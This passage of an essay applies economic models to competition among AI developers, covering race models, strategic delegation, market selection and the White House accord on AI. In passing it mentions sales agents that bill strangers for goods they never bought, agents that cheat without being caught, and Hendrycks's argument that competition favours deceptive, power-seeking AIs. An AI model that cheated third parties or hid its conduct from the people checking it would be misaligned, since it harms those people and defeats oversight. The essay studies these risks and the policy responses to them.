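| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 938 | 1,406 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 1,250 | 625 |

Limiting output to 25 units costs the first firm 16% of its profit and raises its rival's by 27%. Most of the loss comes from the rival's response. If the rival had stayed at 33.3 units, the first firm would have earned 1,042, only 6% less than without restraint.

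If each firm also has a fixed cost, such as rent, that it must pay to stay open, the restrained firm closes only if that cost exceeds 938. If the cost exceeds 1,111, two maximizers couldn't both survive either. So restraint causes the firm to close only if the fixed cost is between 938 and 1,111. With a fixed cost of 500, the restrained firm would still make 438 after paying it, though its owners might be dissatisfied because they could have made 611.

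Profits like these attract new firms. With a fixed cost of 500, a third firm can enter, because three maximizers would each earn 625 before paying that cost. A fourth would reduce each firm's earnings to 400, so it stays out. If one of the three firms then cuts its output by a quarter, it earns 508, barely enough to survive. With a fixed cost of 550, the same cut would put it out of business. Millidge's argument that AI companies have slack therefore depends on how hard it is for new competitors to enter, as well as on how few companies there are now.

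The example also illustrates Nelson and Winter's problem. A firm that always produces 50 units earns more than one that always produces 25 if the rival adjusts its output. But if the rival also always produces 50, the firm that produces 50 earns nothing because the price falls to zero, while the firm that produces 25 earns 625.

### Firms that fail because they maximize

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, a firm that maximizes expected profit is certain to fail eventually, while some firms that don't maximize may survive forever.

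Their firm has a reserve of money that rises and falls with its uncertain earnings, and it goes bankrupt if the reserve reaches zero. They define profit as the expected value today of everything the firm will ever pay its owners. A larger reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but money kept in the reserve has not been paid to the owners. The most profitable policy is to pay out nothing until the reserve reaches a certain level, then pay out everything above that level. A firm that follows this policy never builds a reserve large enough to make it safe, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it.

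An owner who takes out a steady amount smaller than the firm's average earnings lets the reserve keep growing. If the firm starts with a reserve of y, earns m a year on average with variance s, and pays out w a year, its chance of never failing is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

Suppose the shop starts with $200,000 and earns an average of $60,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $100,000. Its owner values money a year from now about 10% less than money today.

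| Payments to the owner | Chance of never failing | Value of the payments today |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above a reserve of $295,000 | 0% | $501,000 |
| $50,000 a year | 33% | $336,000 |
| $30,000 a year | 70% | $244,000 |
| Nothing | 91% | $0 |

The maximizing owner does best in theory but is certain to go bankrupt eventually. With these numbers, bankruptcy takes about 40 years on average, so restrained competitors would have to wait a long time to benefit.

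Investors would presumably rather fund the maximizer, but Dutta and Radner point out that a firm with unusually good prospects can pay investors the going rate without maximizing. An investor who put in the shop's $200,000 would get back payments worth $244,000 even under the third policy, and might accept that if other investments paid less. In one of their own examples, the entrepreneur gives investors the market return and leaves the rest of the payout in the firm. If some firms like this get funding in every generation, almost all the surviving firms will eventually be non-maximizers, even though new maximizers keep arriving.

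The result assumes that investors don't mind risk and all discount the future at the same rate. It also assumes that every available strategy carries some risk and that money reinvested in the firm eventually brings diminishing returns. In the model, nobody can take over a firm that hoards money, and bankrupt firms can't raise new money, although Dutta and Radner argue that costly refinancing would lead to much the same outcome. The firms compete for investment but not for customers. Dutta and Radner's early work on competition for customers suggested that it guarantees neither the survival of maximizers nor their failure. They also cite another model in which firms that aim to survive come to outnumber maximizers, but the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth, so it offers little reassurance about what the most powerful firms do.

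These surviving firms pay their owners less than they could, whereas a restrained AI developer may earn less than it could, which makes survival harder. Suppose restraint lowers the shop's average earnings by 4%, to $57,600, and the owner still takes out $30,000 a year. The chance of never failing drops from 70% to 67%. But if restraint also makes earnings steadier, cutting their standard deviation from $100,000 to $90,000, the chance rises to 74%. A limit on risk may therefore help a firm survive even if it lowers average profit, though a limit that only protects third parties probably won't help unless they can sue the firm.

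### When a goal other than profit earns more

In the two-firm market, the first firm earned the most by committing to 50 units, more than it would have chosen if it had taken its rival's output as given. An owner can make such a commitment by hiring a manager whose goal isn't simply profit, which economists call strategic delegation. John Vickers studied this in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), as did Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

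Suppose the first owner judges the manager on profit plus 25 for every unit sold. The manager therefore treats each unit as worth 25 more than its price, and so produces 50 units. The rival sees this and cuts its output to 25. The firm's actual profit is 1,250, 12.5% more than a manager who cared only about profit would have made.

The rival's owner can do the same. If each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both settle on 20 per unit. Each firm then produces 40 units and earns 800, compared with 1,111 if neither owner had offered a bonus. The agent told to raise the shop's sales is a manager of this kind, so its owner could gain from its aggressiveness until the shop next door installs a similar agent.

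Competing less aggressively can raise a firm's profit when firms choose prices instead of quantities and their products are imperfect substitutes. Suppose each firm's unit sales equal 100 minus twice its own price plus 1.5 times its rival's price. Two profit-maximizing firms would each charge 40 and earn 3,200. If one commits to charging 48, the other's most profitable price rises to 43. The first firm then earns 3,288 and its rival 3,698, at their customers' expense.

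The firm that holds back from full optimization makes more money than before but falls behind its rival. It survives by Alchian's standard because it still makes a profit, but it might not survive in a market where the fastest-growing firm takes over.

It isn't obvious which case describes AI. Developers have to order chips and build data centres well in advance, which resembles choosing quantities, but can change their prices at any time. The benefit of softness also depends on the rival's response. If the rival had kept its price at 40, the first firm would have earned only 3,072, less than if it had never raised its price. A vendor who can loosen a threshold by changing one setting has made only a weak commitment, and an outside audit or a binding contract would be more convincing.

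The comparison with restrained optimizers is also loose. An agent that refuses to bill strangers for things they didn't buy may still charge lower prices than one that cheats. The effect of strategic delegation depends on how a restraint changes the rival's best response, and many safety limits may not change it.

### Selection among AI systems

Gwern Branwen applies the argument from competition to AI in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI answers questions or gives advice and leaves people to act on it, while an agent AI acts by itself. Some people hoped that tools would be safer. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. They are more useful because nobody has to approve each step. They can also become more intelligent because an AI that chooses its own data, experiments and calculations can learn more than one that is given them.

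The shop illustrates the first reason. If the agent drafts 500 emails a day and the owner spends 30 seconds approving each one, approval takes more than four hours. Doubling the agent's speed would double the owner's work. The spread of coding agents since 2016 suggests that Branwen was largely right about the restraint of requiring human approval.

But a limit on autonomy is different from a limit on optimization. A quantilizer can send its own emails, and an agent with a sales target can work through the night without asking anyone. Branwen's second reason applies more widely, because an agent that optimizes its own learning less thoroughly may learn more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on whether most of the benefit comes from reasonable choices of data and experiments or from a few brilliant ones.

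In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour AIs that deceive, seek power and put their own spread ahead of people's interests. Natural selection needs variation, traits that persist from one generation to the next, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems seem to meet all three conditions, since developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do best. Hendrycks's suggested remedies include designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting their actions, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

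When the three conditions hold, which traits spread depends on what developers and buyers select for, and they can select for good behaviour, much as dog breeders do. But buyers can select only for behaviour they can detect. If customers drop the agents they catch cheating, the agents left on the market will be those that don't cheat and those that cheat without getting caught. Hendrycks's argument is therefore most worrying where results are hard to check and the harm falls on people who don't choose the product.

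### Competition that helps the user

Competition can also work in favour of users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who consults several AIs, none of which has quite the same goals as the person. In one example, a doctor's AI advisers all aim to help patients, but each also favours its sponsor's drugs. Because the advisers have different sponsors, their biases can cancel out.

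The main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's. Collina and colleagues measure each goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to every combination of the user's action and the state of the world. If the weighted average differs from the user's own utility by at most ε, apart from a constant, then in any equilibrium the user gets at least

U* − 2ε,

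where U* is what the user could get from a perfectly aligned AI. An equilibrium here is a situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own AI.

The proof is simplest when the user tests all the AIs and then picks one. Suppose the user did worse than U* − 2ε. Any provider could then win the user over by offering what a perfectly aligned AI would offer. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so every provider must like the current outcome at least as much. But a weighted average of their goals nearly matches the user's goal, so they can't all prefer an outcome that is much worse for the user.

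Collina and colleagues also prove versions of their result for users who consult every AI before each decision. These versions need further conditions, for example that a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best available action.

Their experiments test whether a good weighted average is likely to exist. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's. They made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the model's instructions. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single copy. When they used average human film ratings in place of the user's, the reduction was 71–75%. A plain average did worse on the films than the best single model, so the weights matter. The user in the theorem doesn't need to know them, however. In small simulated markets with up to six AIs, the user always did at least as well as the theorem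 predicted, and most markets improved considerably when a second AI joined.

The condition fails if all the AIs share a bias. Suppose two companies' AIs each add 0.2 to the value of prescribing their own drug. An equal average of the two adds 0.1 to the value of each drug. This doesn't affect a choice between the drugs, but when the best treatment is no drug, both AIs are biased toward prescribing one. The smallest possible ε for that average is 0.05, so the theorem's bound on the doctor's loss is 0.1. AI companies may share such biases, for example by wanting customers to use AI more.

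The theorem also offers little to people other than the user. If the shop's owner cares only about sales, competition among AIs could deliver those sales without making the strangers who receive the invoices any better off. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylized. It assumes that the providers reach the equilibrium of a very complex game and that the user makes the best possible use of whatever they offer. The theorem is still a useful reply to the idea that competition always makes AI less aligned, at least where users can recognize good advice.

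### Copying and compounding leads

Dutta and Radner find that the argument from survival holds in their model only if investors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. With even a short delay, firms that don't maximize can survive. A real firm takes years to copy, if anyone can do it at all, but a developer can copy an AI system onto as many machines as it can afford. Rivals usually can't, because leading developers keep their best models private, and chips are expensive. So AI is closer than ordinary business to the case in which Friedman is right, but it doesn't fully meet the conditions.

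A restrained system can also disappear without any firm failing. A shop owner could replace a cautious agent with an aggressive one in an afternoon, and the cautious agent's developer could drop it and sell something else. Evidence that restrained firms can survive is therefore only weak evidence that restrained AI systems will survive. However, a good restrained design could spread through copying just as quickly if people wanted it.

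AI developers can use their current systems to build the next ones, so their leads may also compound. Suppose capability, on some measure, doubles every three months. A restraint that lowers a product's capability by 4% leaves it about five days behind an otherwise identical rival, and the gap doesn't grow. But if the developer uses restrained AI for its research and this slows its progress by 4%, it falls about two weeks behind after one year and six weeks behind after three. By then, its systems are 28% less capable than the rival's.

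A developer could avoid this by restraining only the systems it sells and letting its research systems optimize freely. Those research systems may be its most capable, and no customer would see what they did.

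## Races between developers and rules that bind them all

Whether a developer restrains its research systems depends largely on its own judgment and on what it expects its rivals to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI capabilities to be developed more slowly so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American AI firms soon supported the call. But even a developer that thinks everyone should hold back may expect to lose if it does so alone.

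### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers sell similar agents, and both restrain them. If one developer drops the restraint, it takes business worth 10 from the other. Dropping the restraint also adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost each developer 100, an expected loss of 5 each. If both drop it, neither takes business from the other, and the two risks add up to about 10%. The table shows one developer's expected result.

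| | Rival keeps restraint | Rival drops restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Keep restraint | 0 | −15 |
| Drop restraint | +5 | −10 |

Dropping restraint leaves a developer 5 better off whatever the rival does, because it gains 10 in business and adds only 5 to its own expected losses. So both drop it, and each expects to lose 10 without gaining any business. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers would prefer mutual restraint but neither has a selfish reason to hold back.

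If a developer gains only 4 from its rival by dropping restraint, the gain is less than the 5 in expected accident losses. Each developer then does better by keeping its restraint, even if the other doesn't. The same is true if the advantage stays at 10 but a court makes whoever causes an accident bear a total loss of 250, because a 5% chance of losing 250 is an expected loss of 12.5, which is more than 10.

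Whether developers need binding rules therefore depends on how much performance their systems lose through restraint. If the loss drives away few customers, developers may hold back without a law or agreement. If they would lose a lot of business, agreeing that restraint is wise won't be enough to sustain it.

The example assumes that a developer who drops restraint gains only by taking business from its rival. If dropping restraint also brought each developer more than 10 in new business, both would be better off without it, and only outsiders would have reason to object.

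### What race models assume about safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

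A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so when μ is high, the performance lost to safety is small compared with differences in skill.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, all n teams choose s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

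| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Doubling μ, which halves the relative cost of safety, removes the danger when nobody knows anyone's skill and reduces it in the other cases. This matches the result of the two-developer game. Knowledge of skill makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind.

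These results come from a model in which each team chooses its safety level once, there is a single prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Teams can't watch each other and respond, so the results don't show how openness might help them keep an agreement.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

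s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where X is the computing it spends on safety and p is its performance. A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance grows with the computing spent on it, raised to the power β. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax. They allow θ to be negative for products such as self-driving cars, which sell only if they are safe.

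Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and computing gets cheap enough that a developer doubles what it spends on each purpose. The odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ), so they rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 29% if θ is 2. More generally, cheaper computing makes a race between identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. A fixed limit on optimization gives up more performance as systems improve, so its θ is probably high.

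In this model, if the prize doesn't grow with performance, a large enough government subsidy to any one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win easily without sacrificing safety. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely, since the other developer may cut corners to keep up. Under many settings, subsidizing the developer that worries less about disaster is safer than subsidizing its more careful rival, because the careful developer will sacrifice less safety in response. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of numbers but did not prove them.

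### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

One might expect developers to slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (May 2026 draft), argues that they won't if they all suffer equally. In Tan's model, whoever deploys first pays a cost I and has a probability π of winning a prize V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of the two players D. If the winner takes everything, the expected results are

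- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the other player: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so each player prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose V is 20, I is 8, π is 0.8 and D is 100. Going first has an expected result of −12, against −20 for coming second, so each player rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss and both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D rises to 1,000, the results are −192 and −200, and going first is still better by 8.

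The argument depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. In the two-developer game, each developer adds its own 5% risk, so one developer's restraint halves the danger even if the other shows no restraint. A large enough loss from an accident therefore does deter them. With an advantage of 10, restraint becomes the better choice once each developer's loss from an accident exceeds 200.

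In Tan's model, the incentive to race is stronger if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, with the other numbers unchanged. Even if the prize were worth nothing, the player's expected result would be −28 from going first and −30 from letting the rival go first. A developer that sincerely worries about disaster could therefore be the most eager to race.

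Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which two firms can adjust their speed as they go. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint restraint isn't; when the danger is high, the reverse is true. In between, either can happen, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

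Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both slowed to match it, their profits would grow by 10% a year. If the yearly rate of disaster during a race is constant, both firms gain from mutual restraint when that rate is above 10%. Profit alone is then enough reason for them to want restraint, though they might still fail to coordinate.

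In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a one-off race, knowing a rival's strength may tempt a team to skimp on safety. Firms in a long race, however, need that knowledge to respond when someone cheats. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive.

### People playing an AI race

Experiments can partly test whether people behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of participants played rival companies. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe development, each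 earned 2. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending before each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of that player's choices that were unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every choice was unsafe.

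The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices.

The title is stronger than the evidence for it, which comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% in one full statistical model and 27% in another. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, being one step behind would raise that share to 57% or 56%. Only the larger estimate was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.048, against 0.113). In simpler models, where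 position had the same effect on every player, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. Among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were 80–90% higher if the rival had just chosen unsafe, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. This fits the fear that one developer's lack of restraint will spread, though the researchers warn that the association may not be causal.

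The payoffs also differ from those of an AI race in ways that encourage unsafe choices. Two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose safe, a single unsafe move would win outright with at most a 10% chance of a setback. Its expected value was about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying. Participants recruited online to play for a few pounds may also behave differently from executives who could lose their companies.

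Developers may eventually let AI systems make some of these decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play the same game, extends it to more than two companies, and reports that leading models follow more extreme policies than people do.

### Making every developer bear the cost

If a law requires the same restraint of every developer, none has to fear being the first to hold back. In the two-developer game, a fine of more than 5 would deter a developer from dropping restraint if inspectors always caught offenders. If they caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to be more than 50. The law would also have to define restraint, which for a quantilizer means specifying both the base distribution and the fraction q.

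Liability leaves the choice to the developer but changes how much the developer pays for an accident. California is attempting this with its suit against OpenAI. The main difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer in the example is worth 150, a judgment of 250 costs it only 150, so the expected cost of dropping restraint is 7.5, which is still less than the advantage of 10. A large enough disaster may also leave nobody to sue.

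Tan therefore proposes that developers put up collateral before they deploy and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. With Tan's formula and the earlier numbers, a player without collateral at stake goes first once the prize exceeds 10. Collateral of 50 raises this threshold to 22.5, enough to stop the deployment in the example. Collateral of 200, twice each player's loss from the disaster, raises it to 60, the point at which the prize justifies the risk to both players together. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin, but smaller sums would still help, and the full amount might be feasible for accidents that people would survive.

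Developers could also agree to share the prize. If a developer had to hand back 60% of the business it won by dropping restraint, its advantage would fall from 10 to 4, and it would do better to keep the restraint. In Tan's example, promising the loser more than a quarter of the prize makes waiting worthwhile. This may be easier to enforce than a limit on optimization, because courts and accountants already know how to divide money, but the winner of a race for overwhelming power might refuse to pay.

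A voluntary agreement to hold back needs some other way to punish cheating. Suppose the two developers repeat their game every year, and each threatens to drop restraint permanently if it catches the other cheating. Each values next year's money 10% less than this year's, and there is a 50% chance each year that the race ends for good. If cheating is discovered after one year, the cheater gains 5 but expects later losses worth about 8, so complying is better. If cheating stays hidden for two years, the cheater gains about 7 and the later losses are worth less than 4, so the agreement fails even though both developers still prefer mutual restraint.

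Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one developer could reduce the risk of catastrophe by holding back alone. In the main scenario, three labs race through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. Each lab devotes half its computing to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would cut that share almost to zero and the risk to 6%. If only one lab followed the rule, its rivals would cut their share to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. One lab's restraint would therefore achieve 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

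The 75% starting risk is an assumption taken from another group's scenario. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4%, so the benefit is much smaller. Gan models how fast labs develop AI, not how hard a finished system optimizes, but the comparison is still useful because in both cases a developer gives up some advantage to reduce a risk it shares with others.

Agreements between competitors can also break competition law. Gan notes that joint research and standard-setting are judged case by case under American guidance, and suggests treating safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. A shared limit on how well products may perform could be hard to classify, because it might protect the public but would also relieve the companies of pressure to outperform each other.

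### What the White House accord requires

The main recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not restrict the performance of AI systems. The chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

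According to Gan, the accord asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

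The accord's four commitments don't limit how hard a system may optimize. A company could meet them all while selling a maximizer, as long as the model passed the company's own controls and satisfied its auditors. The accord also sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

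Audits and meetings on common standards could still make restraint more common. An auditor might notice that a vendor had quietly loosened a threshold, and the meetings might eventually produce a shared limit. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals and customers may never learn what the auditors found.

In Gan's model, better safety work would also lead labs to race harder, which would offset part of the benefit. If every lab raised the share of its computing that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, whereas the same safety effort under a common limit on research would reduce it to 4%. The accord's text allows its commitments to be made law, but that alone would only make the audits compulsory.

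### Cheating and rivals outside the rules

A common limit makes cheating attractive, because a developer that secretly breaks it gains an advantage over everyone who complies. Inspectors can probably check how much computing a company uses more easily than how hard its systems optimize. A data centre is difficult to hide, but a developer can loosen an optimization threshold in a minute and tighten it again before the next inspection. Continuous records of the threshold would help, if inspectors could also confirm that the recorded system was the one in use.

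Even reliable monitoring may stop working late in a race. Tan argues that it reduces the pressure to rush while everyone can see that no rival is close to deploying. Once a player learns that a rival is nearly ready, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

An agreement to pause AI development also becomes harder to sustain over time. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two rival countries that stop advancing their best AI while their computing power keeps growing. Each month, a country that cheats would need less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other would have less time to notice and respond. If a secret project would take a year with today's computers, four times as much computing power could in principle cut that to three months. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is sustainable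 only until about month 19. An agreement that also limited the growth of computing power might last longer.

Developers outside the rules are a problem even if everyone bound by them complies. Suppose a law binds only one of the two developers in the original game, and the other drops its restraint. The risk of an accident is 5%, compared with 10% if neither were bound, so the public is safer. But the bound developer expects to lose 15 instead of 10, while its rival expects to gain 5 instead of losing 10. The bound developer therefore has good reason to lobby against the law or move abroad. If its customers switch to the unrestrained rival, the public may lose some of the safety benefit.

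A government can reduce this pressure by applying the same limit to everything sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. That protects restrained companies from foreign competitors at home, but not in export markets or in research that never becomes a product. To cover those, the rivals' governments would have to agree to the limit as well, and each would need a way to check the others' data centres.
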